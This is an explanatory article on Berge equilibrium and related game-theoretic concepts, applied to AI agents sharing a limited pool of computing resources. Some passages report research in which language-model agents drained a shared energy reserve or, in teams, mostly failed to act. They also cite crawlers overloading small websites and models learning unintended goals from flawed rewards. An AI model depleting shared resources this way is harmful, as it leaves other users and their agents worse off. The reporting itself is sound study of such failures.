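# Berge equilibrium and the stability of altruistic AI agents that share resources

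## Games, payoffs and a shared pool of computing time

Berge equilibrium is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. It is an outcome in which the others, even acting together, could do nothing more to help any one participant. The better-known Nash equilibrium describes participants who each look after themselves. The distinction matters for AI because people now delegate work to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can plan, use tools and act with little supervision. Many of these agents share a limited supply of computing time, money or access to a service, and an agent that takes whatever suits its own user leaves less for the rest. Agents built to help one another may or may not produce better results for everyone.

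### Players, actions and payoffs

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that assigns every player a payoff for each combination of actions. A combination with one action per player is called an outcome. Each payoff is a number, and a higher number is better for that player. Nash gave almost the same definition in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950), calling the actions "pure strategies" and the payoffs "payments".

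The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, told in *Basic Solution Concepts and Computational Issues* (Tardos and Vazirani, 2011), two prisoners are on trial, and each may confess or stay silent. If both stay silent, the authorities cannot prove the charges, and each serves a short term of perhaps two years for minor offences. If only one confesses, that prisoner serves less time and the other serves more. Game theorists usually call silence cooperation and confession defection. The payoffs below come from *A Whirlwind Tour of Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides from George Mason University. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

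| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 from cooperating and 5 from defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. A best response is an action that gives a player its highest payoff, given everyone else's actions, so defection is A's best response whatever B does. The same holds for B. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which every player is playing a best response, so no player can raise its own payoff by changing only its own action. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, though both would get 3 if they cooperated.

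Economists describe that waste using Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. It is weakly Pareto efficient when no alternative is better for everyone, which is easier to satisfy. For example, an outcome that gives two players 1 and 1 is still weakly efficient if the only alternative gives them 1 and 2. Mutual defection is not efficient in either sense, because mutual cooperation is better for both players. The other three outcomes are efficient in both senses, including the two in which one player gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so an efficient outcome can be unfair.

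Players may also choose their actions at random. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. Suppose two agents must each send a job to one of two servers. Their jobs finish, for a payoff of 1 each, only if they choose different servers. The game has two Nash equilibria in which the agents choose different servers, and a third in which each agent tosses a coin. Either server then gives an agent an expected payoff of 1/2, so neither agent can gain by changing strategy. Some games have equilibria only in mixed strategies. If one agent wants to use the same server as the other, and the other wants to avoid it, one of them will want to switch whichever servers they choose. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium when mixed strategies are allowed.

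### What a payoff is for an AI agent

In an economics textbook, a firm's payoff is its profit. For an AI agent, "payoff" can refer to a reward in training, a goal in a prompt, or the interest of the person the agent works for, and these often differ.

The training reward is a numerical score that developers use to adjust a model so that behaviour which scores well becomes more likely. It shapes the agent's habits, but an agent usually earns no training reward when it requests computing time in ordinary use. The habits also do not always match what the developers wanted. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on two ways this goes wrong. A reward that measures the wrong thing produces a systematically misaligned model. A model can also learn a coherent goal that nobody intended and then pursue it in conditions unlike its training.

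A goal is easier to identify when it is written in a prompt. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), one prompt instructs each agent in a resource game to "Maximize your Immediate Net Utility for THIS round only" and to disregard future rounds. Agents with this prompt settle on the Nash equilibrium, apart from small random deviations, so the stated goal predicts their behaviour well. But a real user with work to do next week is unlikely to want an agent that ignores it, so the goal in the prompt already differs from what users want.

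A sensible goal does not guarantee actions that achieve it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave four agents the objective of maintaining their own electricity supply and a shared energy reserve to draw on. When energy was scarce, the agents drained the reserve, which damaged the later supply they were also meant to maintain. An analyst who assumed from the prompt that the agents would maximise their supply over the whole run would have predicted the wrong outcome.

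Finally, the user's interest tends to be wider than the prompt. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), simulated researchers each ask an agent to run a queue of jobs on a common budget. They convey the importance of the jobs only through deadlines and consequences. The agent has to infer from these what should run first, so it can follow a message literally and still serve its user badly.

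Game theorists commonly let a payoff stand for everything a player cares about, so an altruist is just a player whose payoff goes up when others prosper. Another approach is to use the payoff only to record how well each party does, and to describe separately whose payoff an agent is trying to raise. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked language models to write strategies for several games under either a "Selfish" attitude, described with words such as "opportunistic", or a "Collective" one, described with words such as "altruistic". Each game used the same rules to compute payoffs under both attitudes. The results can therefore show whether an altruistic agent ends up better or worse off than a selfish one, a question that is hard even to state if altruism is already part of the payoff. Berge equilibrium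 needs the same separation. In the game that follows, the payoff is best read as the benefit to the agent's user, whatever the agent itself is inclined to pursue.

### Three agents and one pool

Three agents draw on a common pool of computing time. Each requests some number of units x, without seeing the other requests. Write X for the total of all three. Each agent then earns

x(12 − X).

The factor 12 − X is the value of one unit. Each unit requested lowers the value of every unit by 1, because jobs wait longer. At X = 12, congestion makes a unit worthless, and beyond that its value is negative.

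To find the Nash equilibrium, take one agent and let t be the total that the other two request. The agent's payoff is x(12 − t − x), or (12 − t)x − x². The derivative with respect to x is 12 − t − 2x, and setting it to zero gives the best response:

x = (12 − t)/2.

If all three agents request the same amount, then t = 2x, so x = (12 − 2x)/2 and x = 3. The total is 9, each unit is worth 3, and each agent earns 9. No agent can earn more by changing only its own request. For example, with the other two at 3, requesting either 2 or 4 earns 8.

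There is also no equilibrium in which agents request different amounts. The best-response condition rearranges to x = 12 − X, and X is the same for every agent, so all agents with a positive request must request the same amount. An agent would request nothing only if the others already requested 12 or more in total, and then the others would do better by requesting less.

The three payoffs add up to X(12 − X), which depends only on the total request X and is largest at X = 6, where it equals 36. If the agents split these 6 units equally, each gets 2 units and a payoff of 12, a third more than at the Nash equilibrium. Unequal splits also give a total payoff of 36. For example, requests of 4, 1 and 1 give payoffs of 24, 6 and 6. All of these outcomes are Pareto efficient, because the total payoff is already at its maximum and one agent can gain only if another loses.

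If all three agents request 2 units, a self-interested agent will switch to 4, its best response to the other two. This raises its own payoff from 12 to 16 and cuts each of the others' payoffs from 12 to 8, so the group's total falls by 4. The total falls because each extra unit lowers the value of every unit the others hold, and their loss does not reduce the payoff of the agent that requests it.

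If the only permitted requests are 2 and 3, the game turns into a prisoner's dilemma with three players.

| Requests of the other two | Payoff from requesting 2 | Payoff from requesting 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 and 3 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 and 3 | 8 | 9 |

Requesting 3 is better in every row, and yet three agents that all do so get 9 each where they could have had 12.

The game is a rescaled version of one in *A Whirlwind Tour of Game Theory*, where n players share bandwidth with a total capacity of 1. Each player uses 1/(n + 1) at the Nash equilibrium, but the total payoff is highest when each uses 1/(2n). With a capacity of 12, the highest possible total is 36 for any number of agents, while the total at the Nash equilibrium is 144n/(n + 1)². This equilibrium total falls from 27 for three agents to about 12 for ten and about 1.4 for a hundred, so a hundred self-interested agents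 would lose about 96% of the possible payoff.

In the bandwidth game, total demand at or above capacity brings the network down and leaves everyone with zero. The slides present the equilibrium at 1/(n + 1) as the only one, but this rule creates others. If every player demands the full capacity, the network fails whatever any single player does, so nobody gains by demanding less. In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, Vahmian and Paarporn (2026) study a related game in which each player earns its own extraction multiplied by a resource level that falls as total extraction rises. They also find infinitely many equilibria in which the resource is destroyed, alongside a single symmetric one in which it survives. The formula x(12 − X) has no such equilibria because payoffs turn negative when X exceeds 12, so an agent facing an overloaded pool does better to withdraw.

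### Where agents meet this structure

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues trace this pattern to work on fisheries in the 1950s, when H. Scott Gordon showed that competition under open access dissipates the surplus a fishery could yield. The same happens to the pool as n grows. Garrett Hardin made such depletion famous in 1968, and it is now usually called the "tragedy of the commons". But it is not inevitable. Elinor Ostrom and others documented communities that sustained shared resources through monitoring and graduated penalties.

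AI agents run into this problem when they share an allowance. OpenAI, for example, limits how many requests and tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) a customer may send per minute. The limits apply to organisations and projects rather than to individual users, so all the agents on a project draw on the same quota. Some groups of models also share a single limit. Failed requests count towards the limits, so an agent that keeps retrying uses up the quota and gets nothing for it. One reason OpenAI gives for the limits is that a single heavy user could slow the service for everyone else.

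Willis and colleagues use a rate-limited service of this kind as their motivating case. Each assistant can consume aggressively for its own user or hold back. The assistants are anonymous to each other and cannot negotiate, and if too many consume aggressively, the service slows for all. They also cite a real case in which programs collecting training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went down. Samoylenko, in *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, adds that agents increasingly share budgets, tools and memory too.

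The payoff x(12 − X) suits congestion, where each additional job slows the others a little. It doesn't suit a hard quota as well, because nothing is lost until the quota runs out and then requests fail. With a fixed budget, the main issue may be whose jobs deserve the money. The pool game also covers only one of the ways in which sharing can fail. In experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, between 4 and 16 agents shared a token budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, against 64% for a single agent serving every user. In larger teams, most agents never acted, and no agent took charge of deciding which jobs should come first. These problems mattered more than the greed that causes a tragedy of the commons.

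Agents that care about each other would avoid this failure in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating helps the other player most, so two players who both reason this way cooperate and get 3 each. In the shared pool, however, an agent helps the other two most by requesting nothing, and if all three do this, the pool goes unused. It is therefore unclear whether agents that act for each other would do better than the 9 each that self-interest yields, and whether such behaviour would last among agents that do not reciprocate.

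## What a Berge equilibrium is

In a prisoner's dilemma, the meaning of acting for others is clear because each player has only one other player to consider. With three agents it is less clear, because what helps one may hurt another, and two agents may be able to help a third only if both change their actions. The definition of a Berge equilibrium covers these cases by specifying who may change actions and whose payoff counts.

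### The definition

Number the players 1 to n. Write s for an outcome, sᵢ for player i's action and s₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except i, and let uᵢ(s) be player i's payoff. An outcome s* is a Berge equilibrium if

uᵢ(s*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ)

for every player i and every combination of actions s₋ᵢ that the others could choose. In words, take any player and hold its action fixed. The others may then change their actions however they like, one at a time or all together. If no such change raises that player's payoff, and the same is true of every other player in turn, the outcome is a Berge equilibrium.

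A Nash equilibrium satisfies a similar inequality, uᵢ(s*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*), in which player i changes its own action while the others keep theirs fixed. Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, call the behaviour behind Berge equilibrium "strategic altruism" because the players are altruistic in how they choose, not in what they prefer. Each payoff can therefore still represent the benefit to that agent's user, as it did in the pool game.

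The inequality puts no limit on what a player could gain by changing its own action. Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2011) conclude in *How to play the games?* that Berge equilibrium is not a solution in the usual sense of non-cooperative game theory, because a self-interested player may have good reason to leave it. The definition also does not depend on the players' motives. When two selfish agents send their jobs to different servers, as in the earlier example, each gets the highest payoff in the game, so the outcome is a Berge equilibrium even though neither agent cares about the other.

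Berge equilibrium can also be defined in terms of best support. A best support for a player's action is a combination of the other players' actions that gives that player the highest payoff from it, and there may be more than one. In a Berge equilibrium, every player receives best support for the action it takes. Haller (2024), in *Berge equilibrium, altruism and social welfare*, points out that the parallel with Nash equilibrium is incomplete. A best response specifies only one player's action, so all the players' best responses fit together into a new outcome. Best supports can conflict because they overlap. With three agents, the best supports for agents 1 and 2 both include an action for agent 3. These actions may differ, but agent 3 can choose only one.

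### From Berge's book to the present concept

The French mathematician Claude Berge introduced a more general form of the concept in his monograph *Théorie générale des jeux à n personnes* (Berge, 1957). As Larbani and Zhukovskii (2017) explain in *Berge equilibrium in normal form static games*, he considered two groups of players, P and K, and an outcome at which K does its best to maximise the payoffs of P. If P and K are the same single player, and this holds for each player in turn, the result is a Nash equilibrium. In the modern Berge equilibrium, P is one player and K is everyone else.

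This has left some confusion in the terminology. *Characterization and Detection of epsilon-Berge Zhukovskii Equilibria* (2014) states that every Nash equilibrium is a Berge equilibrium, which is true in Berge's general sense but false in the modern one. Some authors avoid this confusion by calling the modern concept Berge–Zhukovskii equilibrium. The 2014 paper also introduces an approximate version that tolerates small improvements, up to ε. This version may suit language-model agents, whose choices usually contain some randomness.

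Berge's book had little influence at first. Courtois and colleagues found only two reviews of it. The mathematician John Peck warned in 1960 that it was not an easy book for a beginner, and in 1961 the economist Martin Shubik wrote in *Econometrica* that it would be "of little direct interest to economists". Courtois and colleagues add that the book was in French, contained no applications and relied on graph theory, which few social scientists knew. Luce and Raiffa's more accessible textbook came out the same year as Berge's, 1957.

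A Russian translation appeared in 1961, and Soviet researchers developed the concept. Vladislav Zhukovskii (also spelled Zhukovskiy) gave the definition above in a 1985 paper on differential games, in which players act continuously over time. He proposed Berge equilibrium as a research topic, hoping that it could replace Nash equilibrium in games that have no Nash equilibrium. His student Konstantin Vaisman then found that a player can receive less at a Berge equilibrium than it could guarantee for itself whatever the others did. Vaisman added a condition that excludes such outcomes, and the remaining equilibria are called Berge–Vaisman equilibria.

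Almost all of this work was in Russian until 2004. Colman, Körner and colleagues (2011) did the most to revive interest among psychologists and economists. In *Mutual support in games*, they proposed Berge equilibrium as a model of the cooperation people show in experiments. They noted that about half of the choices in published prisoner's dilemma experiments are cooperative, which is hard to explain if players care only about their own payoffs. This is indirect evidence at best, since people may cooperate for many reasons. As of 2024, Haller knew of no experiment devoted to Berge equilibrium itself.

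### The prisoner's dilemma and its dual

Mutual cooperation is a Berge equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. When A cooperates, B can give A 3 by cooperating or 0 by defecting, so cooperating is the best B can do for A. The game is symmetric, so cooperating is also the best A can do for B.

No other outcome is a Berge equilibrium. At mutual defection, B could raise A's payoff from 1 to 5 by cooperating. If A cooperates and B defects, B could raise A's payoff from 0 to 3, and the remaining outcome fails in the same way with the roles reversed. The same holds in every prisoner's dilemma, because a player always does better when the other cooperates, whichever action it takes itself.

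The same argument applies to the three-agent pool when agents may request only 2 or 3. Whatever an agent requests, it does best when both of the others request 2. So the only Berge equilibrium is for all three to request 2, which earns them 12 each, compared with 9 each at the Nash equilibrium. Colman and colleagues describe a family of such dilemmas, for any number of players, in which each defection subtracts a fixed amount from every player's payoff. In these games, universal cooperation is always the only Berge equilibrium. The result is quite different in the full pool game, where agents may request any amount, including zero.

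A simple way to find Berge equilibria in a two-player game is to give each player the other's payoff, which produces the dual game. The dual of the prisoner's dilemma is as follows.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

In this game A gets more from cooperating whether B cooperates (3 against 0) or defects (5 against 1), and the same holds for B. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the dual, just as it is the only Berge equilibrium of the original.

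In a two-player game, the Berge condition for A is that B cannot raise A's payoff while A's action stays fixed, so B must be choosing an action that gives A the most. In the dual game, B receives A's payoff, so B's choice is a best response. The same reasoning applies to A's choice. An outcome of a two-player game is therefore a Berge equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the dual, and anything known about finding Nash equilibria in two-player games also applies to finding Berge equilibria.

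Swapping the payoffs a second time restores the original game, so every comparison between the two concepts also holds in reverse. Colman and colleagues went through the twelve symmetric games that have two players, two actions each and no ties in a player's ranking of the outcomes. In six of them the Nash and Berge equilibria are the same. The other six form three pairs of duals:

- In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are Nash equilibria, but only the stag outcome is a Berge equilibrium. The dual has one Nash equilibrium and two Berge equilibria.
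- In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each may swerve. There are two Nash equilibria, in each of which one driver swerves, and the only Berge equilibrium is for both to swerve. The dual has one Nash equilibrium and two Berge equilibria, and none of these coincide.
- The prisoner's dilemma and its dual each have one Nash equilibrium and one Berge equilibrium, at different outcomes.

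In the dual of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 when both act in self-interest but only 1 in the Berge equilibrium, so altruism can also leave everyone worse off. Vaisman's condition excludes this equilibrium because either player could guarantee itself 3 by cooperating.

### Help from one player and help from several

A popular summary of Berge equilibrium is that no player can raise another's payoff by deviating. Savva and colleagues describe the norm in a similar way, as "do the best you can for others, given what they do", although their formal definition is the one given above. For two players the summary is accurate. For three or more it describes a weaker concept, unilateral support equilibrium, which Schouten, Borm and Hendrickx (2019) introduced in *Unilateral support equilibria*. Its condition is

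uᵢ(s*) ≥ uᵢ(sⱼ, s₋ⱼ*)

for every player i, every other player j and every action sⱼ. Only player j moves, and everyone else, including i, stays put. Each player's action must therefore be an altruistic best response towards every other player at once, meaning that it gives each of them the highest payoff possible while everyone else's actions stay the same.

Every Berge equilibrium passes this test, because the Berge condition already covers changes by a single player. The converse fails once several players can do together what none of them can do alone. *A new tensor approach of computing pure and mixed unilateral support equilibria* (Safatly and Abdou, 2021) gives a small example in which three players each choose left or right.

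| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs to 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | left | 1, 1, 0 |
| right | right | left | 0, 0, 1 |
| right | right | right | 1, 1, 0 |
| any other combination | | | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose all three play left. Players 1 and 2 already have the highest payoff in the game, so nobody can help them. Player 3 gets nothing, and still gets nothing if only one of the other two switches to right, so the outcome is a unilateral support equilibrium. But if players 1 and 2 switch together, player 3's payoff rises from 0 to 1, so the outcome is not a Berge equilibrium.

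When all three play right, the payoffs are the same, 1, 1 and 0, but this outcome is a Berge equilibrium. The difference is that once player 3 has chosen right, the others cannot give it more than 0. A player can thus receive "best support" and still get very little, because its own action leaves the others no way to help. Here player 3 could get 1 by switching to left.

In the example above, the other two players lose their payoffs by helping player 3. In a larger game from the same paper, players can also miss a joint change that would leave nobody worse off. At one outcome the payoffs are 5, 6 and 4. If players 1 and 2 both switch, the payoffs become 5, 7 and 7. If only one of them switches, all three players are worse off, with payoffs of either 4, −3 and 1 or 3, −3 and −1, depending on who switches. Both 5, 6, 4 and 5, 7, 7 are Nash equilibria and unilateral support equilibria, but only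 5, 7, 7 is a Berge equilibrium. Altruists who each consider only their own next move could remain at 5, 6, 4 indefinitely.

Extending the dual game to three or more players can lead to a weaker concept, the unilateral support equilibrium. With that many players, there are several ways to reassign the payoffs so that nobody keeps their own. Three players in a circle, for example, can each receive the payoff of the player to their left or to their right. Colman and colleagues proved that a Berge equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of every game made this way. However, the outcomes that are Nash equilibria of all these games are the unilateral support equilibria, and some of them are not Berge equilibria. This is because the Nash condition considers only one player changing strategy at a time, so an outcome can meet it in every game even if several players could raise another's payoff by changing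 together.

Which concept is more useful depends on the purpose. Haller notes that Berge equilibrium may seem to require too much coordination when there are more than two players, and Safatly and Abdou mention large charities, which have too many donors to plan together. Unilateral support seems to better predict what altruistic agents do when they choose separately, such as assistants that share a service anonymously and cannot negotiate. Berge equilibrium is the better standard for judging whether a group has missed a chance to help one of its members. Letting agents talk does not remove this difference. In the experiments described earlier, the agents that shared a token budget could message each other but still failed to agree on whose jobs should come first.

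Crettez and Nessah (2020), in *On the existence of unilateral support equilibrium*, also consider mixed cases, where members of a coalition support each other individually and players outside any coalition follow Nash behaviour. Agents that belong to one company but share a service with agents from outside it might fit this description.

### Strong Berge equilibrium

A strong Berge equilibrium is a different concept from a Berge equilibrium, although its name suggests a Berge equilibrium that meets an extra requirement. Both definitions fix one player's action and let all the others change theirs together. In a Berge equilibrium, no such change can raise the payoff of the player whose action is fixed, whereas in a strong Berge equilibrium, no such change can raise the payoff of any of the other players.

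| Concept | Who may change actions | Whose payoff must not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | one player | that player's |
| Unilateral support equilibrium | one player | any other player's |
| Berge equilibrium | all players but one | that of the player who stays put |
| Strong Berge equilibrium | all players but one | that of any player in the moving group |

With two players, the group that deviates is a single player and the condition applies to that player's own payoff, so a strong Berge equilibrium is the same as a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is therefore a strong Berge equilibrium but not a Berge equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is a Berge equilibrium but not a strong one.

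With three or more players, strong Berge equilibrium is stricter than Nash equilibrium. In the pool game with requests of 2 and 3, all three agents requesting 3 is a Nash equilibrium that gives each agent 9. It is not a strong Berge equilibrium, because two agents that both cut their requests to 2 would get 10 each even if the third still requested 3. Haller reports a result of Crettez and Nessah that with three or more players, every strong Berge equilibrium is also a unilateral support equilibrium. But a strong Berge equilibrium need not be a Berge equilibrium. In the left-and-right game, all three playing left is a strong Berge equilibrium, since no two players can benefit either of themselves by changing their moves while the third keeps playing left. It is not a Berge equilibrium, because players 1 and 2 could help player 3 by changing their moves.

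### When all players share one payoff

Developers sometimes train a group of agents on a single shared reward. If that reward is also each agent's payoff, the agents are playing a common-payoff game, and helping oneself no longer conflicts with helping others. *Unilateral Support Equilibrium, Berge Equilibrium, and Team Problems Solutions* (Crettez, 2019) relates the two equilibrium concepts to this kind of problem. The results below follow directly from the definitions rather than from a published theorem.

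When all players receive the same payoff, an outcome with the highest possible payoff is always a Berge equilibrium, because no change can improve on it. Every Berge equilibrium is then also a Nash equilibrium. If one player could raise the common payoff by changing its action alone, any other player would gain while keeping its own action fixed, which the Berge condition forbids.

With two players the converse also holds. Swapping two identical payoffs leaves the game unchanged, so the game is its own dual and the two kinds of equilibrium coincide. With three or more players they can differ. Suppose three agents each choose between job A and job B. Job B is small and needs all three agents. Job A is worth more but needs exactly two, and a third would get in the way.

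| Agents choosing A | Payoff to every agent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 |

If all three agents choose B, each gets 1. An agent that switches to A alone reduces everyone's payoff to 0, so all choosing B is a Nash equilibrium. But if two agents switch to A together, everyone gets 2, including the agent that stayed at B, so it is not a Berge equilibrium. The only Berge equilibria are the three outcomes in which exactly two agents choose A, which are also the best outcomes.

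When players have identical payoffs, raising another player's payoff is the same as raising one's own. The unilateral support equilibria are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria, so they still include everyone choosing B. For the same reason, strong Berge equilibrium coincides with Berge equilibrium. In these games, Berge equilibrium differs from Nash equilibrium only in that it must withstand changes by any group short of the whole, rather than just by one player.

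A Berge equilibrium can still leave everyone worse off than they would be if all the players changed their choices together. Suppose that job A needs all three agents as well, so that three at A get 2 each, three at B get 1 each and any split gets nothing. If one agent stays at B, the other two can only make things worse by leaving. All three choosing B is therefore a Berge equilibrium, although each agent gets half of what it would get if all three chose A. Colman and colleagues found the same problem in the two-player version, the Hi-Lo game, and were surprised that Berge equilibrium did not solve it. Both players prefer the better outcome, but caring about each other gives them no additional reason to choose it, because their interests were already the same.

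## When a Berge equilibrium exists and how hard it is to find

A finite common-payoff game always has a Berge equilibrium. A finite two-player game also has one if the players may randomise. With three players, an agent may be able to help one of the others only by harming the other, and then there may be no equilibrium even if the players randomise.

### Two players

It follows from Nash's theorem that every finite two-player game has a Berge equilibrium in mixed strategies. The game's dual is also finite, so it has at least one Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. That equilibrium is a Berge equilibrium of the original game because the link between the two games also holds for expected payoffs.

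Sometimes a Berge equilibrium exists only if the players randomise. In an earlier example, one agent wants to use the same server as the other, and the other wants to use a different one. Suppose each agent's payoff is 1 if it gets what it wants and 0 if not. Whichever servers they choose, one agent gets 0, and the other could raise that to 1 by switching, so no pure outcome is a Berge equilibrium. If both choose by coin toss, each expects 1/2. This is a Berge equilibrium only because neither agent can help the other, since a coin toss matches either server half the time.

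### One agent with two others to help

Haller gives a game in which three players each choose 0 or 1 and receive

u₁ = s₁ + s₂ + s₃

u₂ = s₁ + s₂ − s₃

u₃ = s₁ − s₂ + s₃.

Every player gains 1 by choosing 1, so the only Nash equilibrium is for all three to choose 1. Player 1 also helps both of the others by choosing 1. Players 2 and 3 each help player 1 by choosing 1, but they hurt each other.

Player 2 must therefore choose 1 to do its best for player 1, and 0 to do its best for player 3. It cannot do both, so the game has no Berge equilibrium in pure strategies. The table lists the four outcomes in which player 1 chooses 1. The other four are not Berge equilibria because players 2 and 3 would both gain if player 1 switched.

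| Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs to 1, 2 and 3 | Shortfalls of 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 0 |

A player's shortfall is the extra payoff that the others could give it while its own action stays fixed. At a Berge equilibrium, every player's shortfall is zero. Corley and Kwain call this quantity "disappointment" and based a search method on it, as Sawicki, Pykacz and Bytner (2019) explain in *Berge equilibria in n-person 2-strategy games*.

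The game has no Berge equilibrium in mixed strategies either. Player 1 does better when player 2 is more likely to choose 1, and player 3 does better when player 2 is less likely to, so no probability is best for both. The game also has no unilateral support equilibrium, because player 2 could always help one of them by changing strategy alone.

An altruistic best response is defined relative to one other player. An agent with several beneficiaries has one for each, and these may be different actions. When they differ, an instruction to "help the other agents" does not determine what the agent should do. Making the agent more altruistic would not resolve this, because player 2 would face the same choice even if it cared only about the other two players.

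Many games don't have this conflict. Suppose each player has an action that is best for every other player, whatever anyone else does. It follows from the definition that if all players take these actions, the outcome is a Berge equilibrium. The pool game with requests of 2 and 3 is an example.

### Three agents that each give away one unit

Conflict is unavoidable when an agent has to divide something among the others. *Example of a finite game with no Berge equilibria at all* (Pykacz, Bytner and Frąckiewicz, 2018) presents a three-player game that has no Berge equilibrium in pure or mixed strategies. The paper gives the game as a table of payoffs, which can be interpreted as three agents who each have one unit of computing time and must give it to one of the other two. An agent's payoff is the number of units it receives.

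No agent can affect its own payoff, so every outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Every outcome is also Pareto efficient, because the payoffs always add up to 3. Neither concept therefore helps to choose between outcomes, but one might hope that Berge equilibrium would.

This game has no Berge equilibrium, even when agents randomise. An agent has best support only when both of the others give it their units, for a payoff of 2. In a Berge equilibrium, all three agents would have to expect 2 each, or 6 in total, but the total is always 3 units. Pykacz and colleagues prove the same result geometrically. They represent the three players' probabilities as a point in a cube and show that the best supports lie along three edges with no point in common.

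Fixed budgets can create the same problem. When agents decide whose jobs to run, tokens spent on one user's job cannot be spent on another's, so supporting any one agent as well as possible may take the whole budget.

The literature on existence is inconsistent. Larbani and Zhukovskii's 2017 review listed existence for three or more players as an open problem, although Haller credits Corley with a counterexample from 2015. Haller also notes that a 2020 book by Salukvadze and Zhukovskiy claims every finite game has a Berge equilibrium in mixed strategies, but the game above is a counterexample.

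### Where Nash's argument breaks down

One standard proof of Nash's theorem starts from any outcome and combines the players' best responses to it into new outcomes. A fixed-point theorem then shows that some outcome is a best response to itself. The fixed-point theorem requires the set of best responses to be convex, which here means that any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. This is always true when a single player is choosing.

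With three or more players, best supports overlap, so they may not fit together into a new outcome. Another problem, which Haller identifies, is that the set of best supports may not be convex. In his example, player 1 receives −(s₂ − s₃)², which is 0 if players 2 and 3 choose the same number and −1 if one chooses 0 and the other chooses 1. Both choosing 0 is a best support, and so is both choosing 1. To mix the two equally, players 2 and 3 would need to follow the same coin toss, but in a mixed strategy each player randomises independently, so they would differ half the time.

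The other payoffs in this game are u₂ = s₁ − s₃ and u₃ = s₁ + s₂. Player 2 needs player 3 to choose 0, and player 3 needs player 2 to choose 1. Player 1 does worse when these choices differ, so the game has no Berge equilibrium.

Lack of convexity cannot be the whole explanation. A shared coin would not give this game an equilibrium, because players 2 and 3 would still need to choose different numbers to help each other. In the earlier game with payoffs such as s₁ + s₂ + s₃, each player has exactly one best support, so convexity holds trivially, yet there is still no equilibrium. The more basic obstacle is that the beneficiaries need incompatible things, even if the agents can communicate or see a common random signal.

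### Searching for an equilibrium

Pure Berge equilibria are easy to find in a small game. For each action of each player, a program finds the highest payoff the others could give that player. It then looks for an outcome in which every player receives the highest payoff possible for the action they chose. Haller shows that the time needed grows no faster than the square of the size of the input, which is essentially the table of payoffs. But the table grows very quickly with the number of agents. Thirty agents with two actions each have more than a billion possible outcomes. For large groups, the search is practical only if the payoffs have a simple structure, such as the formula in the pool game.

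An equilibrium found in this way may not be attractive. Sawicki and colleagues describe two tennis players who choose between recreation and hard work, and a trainer who chooses between fixed pay and pay that depends on results. In the only pure Berge equilibrium, both players choose recreation, the trainer takes fixed pay, and each of the three gets 2. If both players worked hard and the trainer took results-based pay, the players would get 4 each and the trainer would still get 2. That outcome is not a Berge equilibrium because the trainer would get 3 if only one player worked hard. The other player would have to switch to recreation for the trainer's benefit, even though that player's own payoff would drop from 4 to 1.

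Mixed equilibria are harder to find. Haller reports that Nahhas and Corley (2018), in *The computational complexity of finding a mixed Berge equilibrium*, proved that finding one is NP-complete for finite games with k players. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. The natural yes-or-no question here is whether a given game has a mixed Berge equilibrium. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer it in polynomial time for every game.

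A two-player game always has a Berge equilibrium, so deciding whether one exists is hard only for games with three or more players. Computing an equilibrium for two players amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium of the dual game. This problem is complete for a different class, PPAD, which contains search problems that always have a solution.

The hard part of finding a Berge equilibrium is finding which actions each player uses with positive probability. Suppose these are known. The definition then requires that each player, given its own mixture, do equally well against every combination of the actions the others use, and no better against any other combination. These conditions are linear equations and inequalities in that player's own probabilities, so a computer can check them quickly.

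With ten players and two actions each, every player can take the first action, take the second, or mix the two, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases. The payoff table has 10,240 entries, so trying every case is manageable. With three players and twenty actions each, the table has only 24,000 entries, but there are more than 10¹⁸ cases.

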